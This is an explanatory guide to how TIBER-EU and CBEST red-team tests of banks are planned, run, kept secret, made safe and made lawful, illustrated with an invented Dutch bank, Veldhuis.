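In CBEST, the control group must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects a breach. The Bank of England also monitors how the firm keeps the test secret. In TIBER-EU, the test manager should warn the control team lead as soon as the attestation is at risk, so that the team has a chance to fix the problem.

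If the control team can't keep the test secret, the test manager may declare the test invalid. The ECB says the authority may withhold the attestation if the firm or its control team "inappropriately discloses" details to the blue team. This wording doesn't rule out disclosures that the test manager has approved, such as the one to the incident manager in the example. The Commission requires control teams to consider in their risk assessments that a breach of confidentiality could lose the firm its attestation.

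This could be expensive for a firm that is legally required to take the test, because it may have to repeat a process that lasts more than a year. The penalty encourages control teams to be careful, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about a small leak. The Bank of England partly addresses this incentive with a rule like the one in STAR-FS, except that the hired companies report their suspicions to the regulator. But the firm pays these companies, and they may hope to work for it again.

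### Where the secret is weakest

A non-disclosure agreement stops control team members from talking about the test, but they also have to act normally for most of a year. The ECB acknowledges that they may find it hard to do their daily work without raising suspicion. A head of security who usually panics at any sign of an intruder may give the test away by staying calm, and so may a manager who starts asking for a list of the night's alerts every morning. As in the signal detection example, even a vague suspicion could change the result.

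Suppliers also make the test harder to keep secret. The ECB suggests that the lead first speak to a trusted contact at the supplier and discuss the test confidentially with the supplier's senior managers. Any supplier staff who join the control team should know the systems the bank uses there in detail. But they may well be the people who would investigate an attack on those systems, so telling them removes some of the best defenders from the test. A small supplier may have nobody else who can investigate. The bank may still need a supplier's consent for legal reasons, and a company that doesn't know about the test may suspend the testers' accounts, as DigitalOcean did.

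Tests that imitate a dishonest employee can have a similar problem. The Bank of England suggests that firms consider using real employees' profiles and working devices to make these attacks realistic and harder to spot. The employees whose accounts the testers borrow may then have to know at least part of the secret.

A more basic difficulty is that the test can't show how well the control team would make decisions in a real attack, because its members already know who the intruder is. They are at the top of the escalation chain, so their decisions would be the most important ones. If the head of security is on the team, the bank learns how its analysts and incident managers perform but very little about how the head of security would.

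He can also influence the result without meaning to. If he asks about the right server too early, the analysts may find the testers sooner than they would have on their own. If he seems unconcerned, they may give up too soon. He may have an interest in the outcome, since the test measures his own department. The ECB requires the control team to work independently of the defenders and the testers, but a test manager would find little evidence of a hint given in a meeting.

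A bank could reduce the problem by putting the chief operating officer on the control team and leaving the head of security among the defenders. The test would then cover one more level of decisions, but the chief operating officer would probably hear about incidents later and understand them less well. The control team's lead could also keep a record of every conversation between the team and the defenders during an incident, so that reviewers can see which decisions came from someone who knew about the test. After the test, the bank can ask the defenders whether and when they suspected it.

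## How the attack is planned, run and revealed

A TIBER-EU test takes well over a year, but the attack may last only three months. The rest of the time is for choosing targets, researching attackers, writing a plan and, once the defenders know about the test, working out what happened.

Suppose the ECB selects Veldhuis, an invented Dutch bank, for a compulsory test. The ECB can delegate day-to-day oversight to a team at a national central bank. In this example, it chooses De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, and appoints a member of DNB's team as test manager. The test begins when Veldhuis's contact person receives written notification. The table assumes that Veldhuis takes all the time it is allowed and that the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks.

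| Week | Milestone | The ECB's limit or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The notification arrives | |
| 13 | Veldhuis sends the test manager its project plan | At most 3 months after the notification |
| 26 | The board has approved the scope, and Veldhuis has hired both outside firms | At most 6 months after the notification |
| 32 | The intelligence report is ready | About 4–6 weeks |
| 35 | The control team and the test manager approve the attack plan | About 2–3 weeks |
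| 47 | The attack ends, and the blue team learns of the test | At least 12 weeks |
| 51 | The testers deliver their report | At most 4 weeks after the attack |
| 57 | The blue team has delivered its report, and the replay and purple teaming are over | At most 10 weeks after the attack |
| 59 | The test manager has checked both reports | No fixed limit; two weeks assumed |
| 67 | Veldhuis delivers its summary and remediation plan | At most 8 weeks after the check |

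CBEST has a shorter planned schedule than TIBER-EU. The Bank of England estimates about 6 weeks for setting up the test, 10 for intelligence, 14 for the attack and its review, and 4 for closure, or 34 weeks in total, but the average test lasts 9 to 12 months. The intelligence phase is longer than in TIBER-EU, partly because the testers also draft their attack plan during it.

### From a function to a flag

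Veldhuis first lists its critical or important functions. The ECB considers ten a sensible maximum for one test, and a bank that leaves a function out has to explain why. Veldhuis includes three: sending customers' payments, keeping savings accounts and running online banking.

Testers attack a function such as payments through the systems it depends on, so the control team has to identify those systems for each function. In DNB's template for this step, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Format* (2026), the bank first divides each function into subfunctions. For payments, these might be taking the customer's order, checking it for fraud and releasing the money. The bank then lists the systems that support each subfunction.

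The control team sets at least one flag for every system. Each flag involves breaching a basic property of a secure system. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity that nobody can alter it without permission, and availability that the system works when people need it. Veldhuis's flags might look like this:

| Function | System | Flag | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
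| Payments | The server that releases transfers | Send €1 to an agreed account without the approval of bank staff | Integrity |
| Savings accounts | The customer database | Copy ten invented customer records that the control team has planted | Confidentiality |
| Online banking | The login servers | Gain the power to shut the servers down, without using it | Availability |

The last flag stops short of an actual shutdown because that would lock customers out. The Bank of England likewise suggests that testers could stop once they are in a position to launch a destructive attack.

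The flags set the testers' targets but not the route to them. The testers may enter through any part of the bank's network, including a forgotten branch-office server that supports no critical function. Some functions in scope may never be attacked, depending on the intelligence and the route the testers find.

Veldhuis's board and the test manager both approve the scope. In CBEST, the regulator first names the business services it wants to test. The firm then proposes the systems behind them, and the two agree on "compromise actions", which are much like flags. A British firm is therefore less able to steer the testers away from a weak service.

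### Choosing whom to imitate

The threat intelligence provider now spends four to six weeks researching the bank and its likely attackers. It looks for things an attacker could use, such as leaked employee passwords, software with known flaws and revealing posts on social media. It also studies which groups might attack Veldhuis, what they want and how they work.

A real group might prepare for months and break the law to learn about the bank's internal network. The provider can't do that, so Veldhuis gives it an overview of the systems in scope, the bank's own assessment of its threats and examples of recent attacks. Testers call this a "grey box" test, unlike a "black box" test, where they start with only what they can find out for themselves. According to the ECB, banks that share more relevant information get more out of the test.

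The provider presents a long list of possible scenarios, which together cover every function in scope. The control team lead then selects at least three, including one that threatens availability, one that threatens integrity and one that threatens confidentiality. Veldhuis's lead chooses:

- **Integrity:** a criminal gang that wants to send fraudulent transfers
- **Confidentiality:** a foreign state's hackers, who want to know how much certain customers have saved
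- **Availability:** extortionists who will shut down online banking unless Veldhuis pays

The lead has to consider the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views and the testers' opinion of what is feasible. This should make it harder for the lead to pick only attackers the bank already handles well.

Intelligence describes attackers that someone has already seen, so a test based on it alone could miss new methods. The ECB therefore allows one of the three scenarios to be a "scenario-X", which doesn't have to follow the intelligence. The provider can build it around techniques that experts expect but nobody has used yet. If the lead hasn't chosen a scenario-X, the testers can still turn one of the scenarios into one during the attack, provided the control team and the test manager agree.

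### The attack plan

The testers have two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) asks them to describe, for each scenario, which attacker they are imitating, which flags they aim to capture and the path they expect to take, with alternatives in case it fails. They also set dates for getting in, moving through the network and getting out, and list the help they might need if they miss a date.

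The scenarios must be independent, and the testers can run them in parallel or in sequence. The testers have to consider how likely each scenario is to set off an alarm. Veldhuis's testers put the state hackers first, because state hackers work quietly, and the extortionists last, because an early alarm would put the analysts on guard for the rest of the test.

The testers also tell the control team which internet addresses, domain names and files they will use, so that the team can distinguish the testers from a real intruder. They may ask the team not to visit certain websites, since a visit from inside the bank could alert the defenders. The control team tells the testers which dates to avoid, for instance when the finance department is preparing the quarterly accounts.

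Both the control team and the test manager must approve the plan and any later changes to it. However, the ECB doesn't want the testers to follow the plan rigidly. They may improvise, even with techniques that aren't in it, as a capable attacker would when one approach failed. Needing a new approval for every change of approach would slow the attack, and listing several alternatives in the plan avoids some of the delay.

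### Twelve weeks of attack

In each scenario, the testers first try to gain a foothold, perhaps on an employee's laptop or an internet-facing server. The foothold rarely gives them access to anything important, so they move from machine to machine, gathering access rights until they reach the system they want. There they try to capture the flag. Finally, they leave with any data they have copied, which gives the bank a last chance to notice them.

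In the state-hacker scenario at Veldhuis, nobody notices the testers. They get into an employee's laptop in week 2 of the attack, move slowly for three weeks, and copy the ten planted records in week 5.

The testers meet the control team and the test manager at least once a week, partly to review the risks. The ECB strongly recommends daily meetings as well, especially at critical moments.

Sometimes the testers find a hole so dangerous that the bank shouldn't leave it open until the test is over. The control team can have it fixed straight away, while trying not to reveal the test. Under CBEST, if the intelligence provider finds the hole before the attack, the firm may close it. The testers can later simulate it as if it were still open, so that the discovery doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

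### Leg-ups

The criminal-gang scenario goes less well. By the end of week 6 the testers control an ordinary employee's account, but they can't find a way from the office network to the separate payments network. They have reached the deadline in the plan, so the control team gives them the login of a payments clerk.

This is a leg-up, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) defines as help or information that lets testers continue when they can't advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative. Real thieves could study the bank for a year, or bribe or threaten the clerk, but the testers have 12 weeks and their contract forbids bribes, threats and blackmail. Without leg-ups, a test could end at the first obstacle that real thieves would have got past.

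The control team and the test manager must both approve a leg-up, which the control team then provides. They discuss likely leg-ups before the attack so that the bank can prepare them without raising suspicion. A clerk's login might take weeks to arrange if the people who create accounts don't know about the test.

The ECB rules out leg-ups that give the testers direct access to a flag or switch off security controls. At Veldhuis, the control team couldn't disable the monitoring on the payments network or hand over an account that can release transfers by itself, because the testers would then capture the flag whether or not the bank's defences worked. The bank should supply only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical constraints.

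With the clerk's login, the testers find a flaw in the approval process and send the €1 transfer in week 8. They have captured the flag, but this means something different from capturing it without help. As an illustration, suppose that in 12 weeks the testers have a 50% chance of getting into the bank, a 20% chance of reaching the payments network from there, and a 90% chance of sending the transfer once they reach it. Then:

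chance of capturing the flag without help = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9%

In nine tests out of ten, the testers would never reach the payments network, and the bank wouldn't learn how weak its approval process is. If the control team gives them a leg-up onto that network whenever they get stuck inside the bank, they capture the flag 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. The bank's defences are the same in both cases, so a reader who counted captured flags and ignored the leg-ups would think the bank five times as easy to rob as it is.

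Veldhuis has learned that a criminal with a clerk's login could steal money, but not how likely a criminal is to get one. It shouldn't assume that the barrier between its two networks is sound, since the testers might have found a way through by week 10. It also couldn't work out percentages like those above from its own results, because a single test gives only one try at each step.

The leg-up also leaves the bank with less evidence about its defenders. A real gang would have had to steal the clerk's login, which might have set off an alert. Because the testers are given the login, the bank doesn't find out whether its analysts would have noticed the theft.

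A control team that wanted a flattering result could delay a leg-up until the testers ran out of time. The ECB tells control teams to be ready to give leg-ups without undue delay, and the deadlines in the plan make delays easier for the test manager to notice.

In CBEST, testers and firms can agree to "de-chain" an attack, which is much the same as granting a leg-up. The testers state in their plan when they may ask for help, and the regulator has to agree. If the testers still can't carry out every scenario in full, the firm should consider extending the test.

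### When the blue team catches the testers

In week 9 the testers begin the extortion scenario. An analyst notices them near the login servers, locks the accounts they are using and disconnects two machines. She believes she has stopped criminals, so the test is still secret. The bank has learned that its defenders can catch this kind of attack.

The control team must now propose a way to continue, and the test manager must approve it. The testers may have another route ready, or they can pause until the analysts are less alert. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) says testers commonly make the mistake of returning from a pause with the same methods the defenders have just caught.

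The control team could also use a cover story and tell the analysts that what they found was a small local penetration test. This could end the alarm without revealing the larger test, but analysts who believe it may also dismiss the next strange login.

The control team lead can also suspend the test after consulting the test manager, for example if the defenders find a real intruder while the test is running. The defenders would then need to deal with the intruder without having to work out which traces the testers left, and the control team might have to tell them about the test.

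Veldhuis's testers pause for a few days and return by a different route in week 10. The analysts catch them again within hours. The testers have little time left to prepare a third route, so the control team proposes limited purple teaming, in which the testers and some of the defenders cooperate for the rest of a scenario. The ECB allows this only if the lead has already suspended the test, there is no other way to continue, and the test manager agrees. The time spent on purple teaming counts towards the 12-week minimum.

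In this case they choose "catch-and-release". The control team tells the analysts that someone is testing the login servers, but not that it is a TIBER-EU test or that there were other scenarios. When an analyst finds something suspicious on those servers, she asks the testers over a dedicated channel whether it is theirs. If it is, she records the catch and unlocks the account so the testers can continue. By the end of week 12 the testers are able to shut the servers down, and the analysts have caught them five more times along the way.

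The ECB describes two other forms. In a collaborative proof of concept, testers and defenders demonstrate a weakness together, perhaps with dummy data or on a test system, because trying it on the live system would be too dangerous. In a war game, the defenders know which flags the testers want to capture and try to stop them. A war game suits a test that the defenders have learned about very early, when most of the planned attack would otherwise go unused.

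The bank may also need limited purple teaming for reasons other than the testers being caught. Defenders who suspect a test may stop following their normal procedures, so keeping up the pretence would produce misleading evidence. In other cases, the defenders' response is about to disrupt a critical function, or they have already called the police.

Veldhuis's two detections in weeks 9 and 10 are evidence of what its analysts can do without warning. The analysts already knew where to look when they made the five later detections, so those aren't evidence of the same ability. Readers need to consider the two groups separately, and the bank has to state in its summary where it used purple teaming during the attack and under what conditions.

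### The two reports

Once everyone managing the test agrees that the attack is over, the control team lead tells the blue team about the test. The analysts learn that the "extortionists" were part of a larger attack, and that someone copied customer records seven weeks ago without being noticed.

The testers have four weeks to write their report. They list the flags they captured and missed, the routes that worked and failed, every leg-up, and what they saw the defenders do. They also say how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. The testers at Veldhuis imitated a foreign state, but they might conclude that a moderately able hacker with ready-made tools could have copied the same records. This would worry the bank more than the captured flag, because there are many more such hackers than state agencies.

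The testers also estimate what they could have done with more time and resources. This partly makes up for the limits of a 12-week test, but they may overestimate what they would have achieved.

The blue team then compares the testers' timeline with its own records. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks the team to list which actions it detected and how it responded, and to search its logs for traces of those it missed. Some of the missed actions will have left traces. At Veldhuis, the database server recorded the copying of the ten records, but no one had connected that server to the monitoring system. The bank can fix such gaps by connecting the server or writing a new alert. Other actions may have left no trace, and the bank has to start collecting the data needed to detect them.

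The defenders may dispute the testers' findings if they give reasons. They can also accept a finding but reject the proposed repair, perhaps because it would break another system the testers didn't know about. Since the defenders write their account with the testers' report in front of them, they could easily persuade themselves that they had been suspicious all along. The ECB wants them to support their account with evidence such as log entries and the times they opened incident tickets.

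### Replay and purple teaming

In the replay, the two teams go through the attack step by step, with the testers explaining what they did and the defenders explaining what they saw and asking questions. For example, an analyst may say that she did look at the strange laptop in week 3 but closed the alert because its owner was travelling. Neither team could have learned this from its own records. The teams also discuss what else the testers could have achieved and how the bank could stop them next time.

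The two teams and the control team then choose topics together for a purple teaming exercise. The testers might repeat their copying of the records on the live database while the analysts adjust their monitoring until an alert appears. The teams can also try something that was too risky or time-consuming during the attack. Part of the exercise may be a discussion in which senior managers work out how Veldhuis would restore online banking after a real shutdown. The testers couldn't check this during the secret attack because they weren't allowed to shut anything down.

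The blue team has ten weeks after the attack to deliver its report. The replay and the purple teaming must take place within the same ten weeks, preferably when most of the report is ready. These sessions depend on the blue team's work, so there would be no time for them if the team took the full ten weeks to do it. Where possible, the testers remove their tools only after these sessions.

### How CBEST scores the defenders

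At this stage, the Bank of England's guide instead has the testers use a standard set of indicators, some of them numerical, to assess how well the firm detected and responded to the attack. It does not call for a separate blue team report or a purple teaming exercise.

The firm first scores itself on each indicator and gathers evidence for its scores. The testers interview the security operations centre and the incident response team, challenge scores that look too generous, and decide the final scores. The regulator should receive the assessment within two weeks of the end of the attack, and the firm can't vet the results first. The testers' draft report is generally due in the same two weeks. The regulator then holds a workshop with the control group and both hired companies to go through the findings.

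Scores make it easier to compare firms, or to see whether a firm has improved since its last test. But they may not reflect differences between the attacks. A firm that caught clumsy testers could score higher than one that missed excellent ones. TIBER-EU's two reports are harder to compare across banks, but they show more precisely where an attack could have been stopped, and they include the defenders' own account.

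### The remediation plan and the attestation

The test manager checks both reports and notifies Veldhuis, which then has eight weeks to deliver a summary of the test and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the underlying cause, the repair, its priority and expected completion date, who is responsible for it, and the risk of not repairing the weakness. The cause often matters more than the weakness. Nobody at Veldhuis was responsible for connecting new servers to its monitoring, so if it connects only the one database server, a dozen others may still have the same problem.

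Before the test manager approves the summary, the control team, the defenders and the two hired firms meet to give one another feedback. The ECB supervisors responsible for the bank then assess the results and the plan. In CBEST, the supervisors track the repairs until the firm confirms they are finished, which usually takes six to twelve months or longer.

The test ends with an attestation, in which the authority states when the test took place, how many days the attack lasted, which functions were in scope and which of those the testers did not attack. It also records whether the hired firms met the required standards. The attestation confirms that Veldhuis ran the test properly, so the bank can receive one even though its testers captured all three flags.

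## How harm to live systems is prevented

At Veldhuis, the testers sent their €1 through the server that releases customers' wages and rent, so a mistake could have stopped real payments. According to the ECB, a test could leave users unable to reach a system (a denial of service), cause an unexpected crash, damage critical systems, or lead to data being lost, modified or disclosed. The European Commission lists the same harms in the recitals of the EU rules.

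Some of these harms are much easier to repair than others.

| Harm | How it might happen at Veldhuis | What the bank could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or crash | An attack program overloads the payments server | Restart the server and send the delayed payments |
| Altered data | A command meant for one account changes thousands | Restore a backup and re-enter every later transaction |
| Lost data | A tool deletes files that another program needs | Recover what it can from backups and other systems |
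| Disclosed data | A thief takes customer records from a tester's laptop | Warn the customers, whose records can't be made secret again |

Backups and emergency stops do little about disclosure, so the bank has to prevent it in advance. This is one reason for Veldhuis to plant ten invented customer records as a flag, because leaking them would hurt nobody.

### Before the attack

The control team makes its first risk assessment during preparation, months before the testers attack. The ECB wants the team to consider what the testers could interrupt at the bank and its suppliers, what confidential data the hired firms will see, how an alarm could escalate, and whether the bank might fail to restore its systems fully. The team must also consider the wider financial system, because a bank that can't send payments leaves other banks waiting for money.

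The team updates the assessment as the plans become more specific. When Veldhuis sets its scope, the payments server is only a name on a list. Once the testers have written their plan, the team knows they intend to attack the software that approves transfers and can ask its own specialist what happens when that software receives a faulty request. The team must consult the test manager before the testing phase and revise its safety measures if the manager finds them inadequate. The European Commission adds that in some cases the firm's board may need to approve the measures.

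A risk assessment covers only the dangers that someone on the team thinks of, and the team is deliberately small. Suppose an administrator at Veldhuis knows that an ordinary vulnerability scan has crashed the payments server twice. He is on the blue team, so nobody can ask him about it without risking revealing the test.

The next precaution is to make sure the bank can recover. The ECB tells firms to check, before any testing, that they have ways to back up and restore the systems in scope. If a mistake corrupts the customer database at 3 p.m. and the last backup is from midnight, restoring it loses 15 hours of changes, unless the bank keeps a separate record of recent transactions. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. But a sudden order to practise restoring exactly the systems in scope could make staff suspect a test, so the control team may have to rely on the results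 of routine recovery exercises.

The contract with the testers sets limits on what they may do. Besides bribes, threats and blackmail, the ECB wants it to forbid:

- destroying equipment without authorisation
- changing information or systems in an uncontrolled way
- intentionally interrupting a critical or important function
- bringing systems outside the agreed scope into the test without authorisation
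- disclosing the results without authorisation

The qualifying words allow a realistic attack. Testers may change data if they do so in a controlled way, as with the €1 transfer. The list deters recklessness but can't prevent mistakes, and because of the same qualifying words, a purely accidental outage may not break any of its rules.

The contract can settle who pays for a mistake. In its guidance on hiring providers, the ECB (2025) suggests asking whether the testers have insurance for negligence, misconduct and activities outside the contract. It also suggests asking how they exploit flaws and how they make sure that this is safe. Safe methods probably matter more to the bank than insurance, because insurance can't undo a day of missed payments.

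### One step at a time

Once the attack begins, the ECB wants the testers to proceed stage by stage. Suppose Veldhuis's testers find an old server with a known flaw on their way to the payments network. The program that exploits the flaw corrupts part of the server's memory. This usually gives the testers control of the server but sometimes crashes it.

A careful tester would first identify the exact software version and find out what else runs on the server. She might try the program on a copy in her own laboratory. Then she must decide whether to go ahead, wait until night or look for another route. The ECB notes that testers may also need to contact the control team urgently, for example just before they advance towards a flag. Someone on that team may know that the old server also handles cash withdrawals.

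Small risks add up over a long attack. As an illustration, suppose the testers take 40 risky steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing an outage:

chance of at least one outage = 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

If they recognise and avoid the most dangerous steps, reducing the average risk to 0.05%, the chance of an outage is about 2%.

The testers' judgement before each risky step is the main protection against a crash. A server can fail within a second of receiving a command, before anyone can intervene, and most other controls only limit what happens next. This is why the authorities insist on experienced testers. Relying on their judgement assumes that the attacker works slowly enough for a person to consider each step, which may not be true of an AI attacker.

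Judgement can fail too. A live server may behave differently from its laboratory copy, or a tester who is behind schedule in week 11 may take a risk she would have refused in week 2.

### Logs and meetings

The testers log all their actions, partly for the replay and partly for emergencies. If the payments server slows down at 2:10 p.m., the control team can check whether the testers did anything to it at 2:09. If they did, the log shows which command to reverse. If they didn't, the bank can look for another cause without stopping the test.

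A log doesn't prevent harm by itself, and it can be incomplete, because an attack tool may create files or change settings without the tester's knowledge. If the testers' clock is five minutes fast, the log may point to the wrong command. The log could also help a real attacker, because it describes how to break into the bank. The ECB therefore suggests asking testers how long they keep their logs and how they destroy test results.

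The regular meetings let the control team spot risky steps before the testers take them. The ECB wants the daily meetings to cover what the testers have just done and what they will do next. If the testers plan to try the login servers on Friday, the control team can tell them that many customers receive their wages that day. With only a weekly meeting, the team could learn of a risky step six days after the testers had taken it, and even a daily meeting is too slow once something has broken.

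### Stopping the attack

The control team may order a temporary or complete halt at any time over concerns about actual or possible damage to a system. The ECB also describes the lead suspending a test after consulting the test manager. The sensible way to combine the two is to stop the testers immediately and then discuss with the manager how long to wait.

An emergency stop can still take a while because the test is secret. At Veldhuis, an operator might notice the slow payments server at 2:10 p.m. and assume it is an ordinary fault. The problem doesn't reach anyone who knows about the test until 2:40, when the head of security hears of it. The head of security calls the testers at 2:45, and they stop at 2:50. In an announced test, the operator could have called the testers directly.

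The testers' software may keep running after the testers themselves have stopped. After breaking into a computer, testers often leave a small program on it, called an implant, that contacts their server for instructions. To avoid being noticed, it may do this only once every few hours. A command to shut down won't reach the implant until it next makes contact, and won't reach it while the defenders are blocking the connection.

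Testers can prepare for this by building limits into the implant. The ECB lists "scope and date kill switches" among the technical procedures for cleaning up, but doesn't define them. With a date limit, the implant typically checks the computer's clock and stops working after a set day, such as the last day of the attack. With a scope limit, it runs only where it finds some sign of the target, such as the name of the bank's internal network. If an employee forwards an infected attachment to a friend at another company, the implant should do nothing there.

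These limits work without human decisions during the attack, but someone has to set them correctly beforehand. An implant could keep running for months on a computer with the wrong date. A supplier's laptop connected to the bank's network might pass the scope check even though the supplier never agreed to the test. A kill switch stops only the program, so an administrator account that the testers created with the program would still exist.

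### Real intruders and dangerous flaws

The control team recognises the testers by a list of addresses and files they provide before the attack, but that list can go out of date. The ECB asks for it only "to the extent possible at this stage", since testers who improvise will use new tools later. If the testers don't update the list, the control team may mistake them for criminals, and the bank could lose part of its test. Mistaking a real attack for the test would be much worse, so an unexplained intruder should be treated as a criminal until someone proves otherwise.

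Criminals could also break into the testers' own servers, which hold stolen passwords and working connections to the bank. The ECB wants the testers to tell the control team where these servers are, how they protect them, and how they secure the data they copy out of the bank.

The testers may also find a flaw that a real criminal could exploit right away. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, since replaced by the 2024 guide, required the intelligence provider to tell the firm immediately about any major vulnerability or imminent threat. The ECB suggests that contracts require testers to report flaws to the control team and, if the flaw is in a widely used product, to the product's vendor, which can then protect other banks too.

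The control team has to weigh the danger of leaving the flaw open against the danger of repairing it in a hurry. An untested repair to the payments server could cause the same outage as an attack. But if the team leaves the flaw open to keep the test realistic and a thief uses it, the bank will struggle to explain that decision to its customers.

### When the defenders cause the outage

Even if the testers make no mistakes, the defenders may shut down an important system to stop them. The control team can step in when an analyst proposes to shut down a server, but security software can automatically disconnect a suspicious machine within seconds, too quickly for the team to intervene. An analyst can also cause an outage with a step that looks minor. For example, if the testers take over an account that a program uses to send nightly payments to other banks, and an analyst locks it, the payments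 stop. The testers could avoid such accounts, or ask the control team which processes depend on an account before using it.

The defenders' changes can also cause trouble long after the attack. An analyst who hurriedly blocks a range of internet addresses might cut off a supplier that connects only once a quarter. The ECB suggests that the blue team list the configuration changes it made during or after the attack. The bank can then decide which ones to keep.

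### Cleaning up

After the test, the hired firms restore the systems, following a plan they make with the control team and the defenders. According to the ECB, this includes removing backdoors and other malware, shutting down the connections to the testers' servers, and deleting or changing every password and secret key the testers obtained. The testers must also safely dispose of the data they collected.

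Ideally this clean-up waits until after the replay and the purple teaming, which can be ten weeks after the attack. The delay lets the defenders study the tools where the testers left them, but it also gives a real intruder more time to find them. Veldhuis could reduce this risk by changing the most powerful stolen passwords as soon as the attack ends and keeping only the tools that the two teams need for the replay.

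Backups can undo the clean-up. If Veldhuis backs up an infected laptop during the attack and restores it a year later, the testers' implant comes back with the employee's files. The ECB wants the bank to have procedures for this case. An expiry date in the implant would also help, because the restored copy would not run.

The testers rely mainly on their own log to know what to remove, so they may leave behind anything they didn't record. The defenders can check independently by searching the bank's computers for the files and addresses in the testers' report.

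### How CBEST differs

The risk management section of the Bank of England's 2024 guide covers many of the same points. It differs mostly in how much the authority specifies and how closely it is involved.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before the test, with regular reviews of the safety measures | Before and during the test, with updates as the plans develop |
| Testers' safety measures | A separate risk management plan | Part of the attack plan, with controls for each scenario |
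| Authority's role | Receives the testers' risk plan and can ask for the firm's project document | Comments on the control team's assessment and can have the team revise its measures |
| Power to halt | A temporary halt | A temporary or complete halt |
| Backup check and forbidden acts | Not in the risk management section | Both included |

The Bank of England leaves more of the detail to the firm and its accredited testers. For instance, it wants the contract to include an agreement on escalation and disruption, but lets the parties set the terms. It also warns that some scenarios may fall outside the test's scope, such as flooding a website with traffic from thousands of computers. A careful British firm would probably check its backups anyway, so the two schemes may differ less in practice than in their written rules.

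The Bank of England also tells firms to remove server names and other technical details from their reports before sending them to the regulator. This limits the damage if the regulator's copy leaks, but makes it harder for the regulator to judge from the report whether a particular step was safe.

### How often tests cause harm

The ECB and Bank of England guides do not include figures for how often tests cause outages or damage data. The Democratic National Committee took almost two days to find out that its false alarm came from a test, but that test had no proper control team, so it is weak evidence about the risk under CBEST or TIBER-EU.

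A lack of public reports of accidents would be weak evidence that the tests are safe, because the firms keep their tests secret and their reports confidential. A bank whose website failed for an hour during a test could truthfully tell customers that it had a technical problem. But long outages at large banks are much harder to hide, and regulators would be unlikely to make these tests compulsory if they often caused them. Serious accidents are therefore probably rare, although it is hard to say how rare.

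If 100 tests had caused no outages, the true outage rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that 100 tests in a row would cause none.

The authorities could publish better evidence without naming any bank. National authorities can already share anonymised lessons from their tests with a knowledge centre that the ECB hosts. A yearly count of emergency halts would be especially useful. Halts are probably more common than outages, so counting them would give more information about the risk after only a few dozen tests.

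## What makes the attack lawful

Veldhuis's testers used a payments clerk's login to send €1 without the approval of bank staff, as a thief would. Their attack was legal because the bank had permitted it. Without that permission, they could have gone to prison even if they had taken nothing and reported every flaw they found to the bank.

### The same acts without permission

Under section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is a crime to make a computer do anything in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. It rises to five if the person meant to commit a further crime, such as fraud, and to ten for an unauthorised act by someone who means to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one.

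Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Consent to one kind of access therefore doesn't cover another. A tester who is allowed to read a customer's balance still commits a crime if she knowingly changes it without permission.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who exceed the authorisation they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly, holding that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or folders that are off limits to them. A police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate in a police database had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter.

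In the EU, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right", at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. Access is without right unless the owner, another right holder or national law allows it. According to its recitals, the directive creates no criminal liability for someone a company has assigned to test its security. Each country defines the offence in its own law, so a test of a bank with branches in three countries may fall under three criminal laws.

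### Reform in Britain

Researchers who look for flaws without an invitation have no such permission. The testing company NCC Group complains in *Now is the time to CyberUp* that the British Act bans all unauthorised access without distinguishing criminals from professionals who act in the public interest. Campaigners have asked for a change since January 2020, according to Computer Weekly.

On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws and comply with certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). The opposition wanted a firmer timetable. In February 2026 it proposed making ministers review the need for such a defence within 12 months of another bill becoming law, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. In May 2026 the government included reform of the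 Computer Misuse Act in its legislative programme. The CyberUp Campaign expects the reform in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to its *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

The defence may be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that it would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without checking whether it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 security professionals. They would also have to do the work personally, and the plans leave open whether an AI agent's work could count.

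The reform would make little difference to the testers in a CBEST assessment, because the firm has already consented to what they do. It matters more to threat intelligence providers, who can study a criminal gang by getting into the servers it attacks from. The gang won't consent, and The Record reports that accessing them without consent is still a crime in Britain. A researcher who had done this while working with the police asked a senior officer about the risk. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but a company would struggle to get insurance on the basis of that assurance.

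### Who can give permission

A bank can authorise attacks only on what it controls, and a large bank depends on many things it doesn't control.

| What the testers want to attack | Who would usually have to agree |
|---|---|
| Veldhuis's own payments server | Veldhuis |
| Software that Veldhuis runs on a cloud company's machines | Veldhuis, within the cloud company's rules |
| The cloud company's own machines and network | The cloud company |
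| An office in a rented building | Veldhuis for its own rooms, the landlord for the shared entrance |
| An employee's private phone | The employee |

The person who signs for the bank must also have the authority to do so. A branch manager, for example, probably can't authorise an attack on the payments server.

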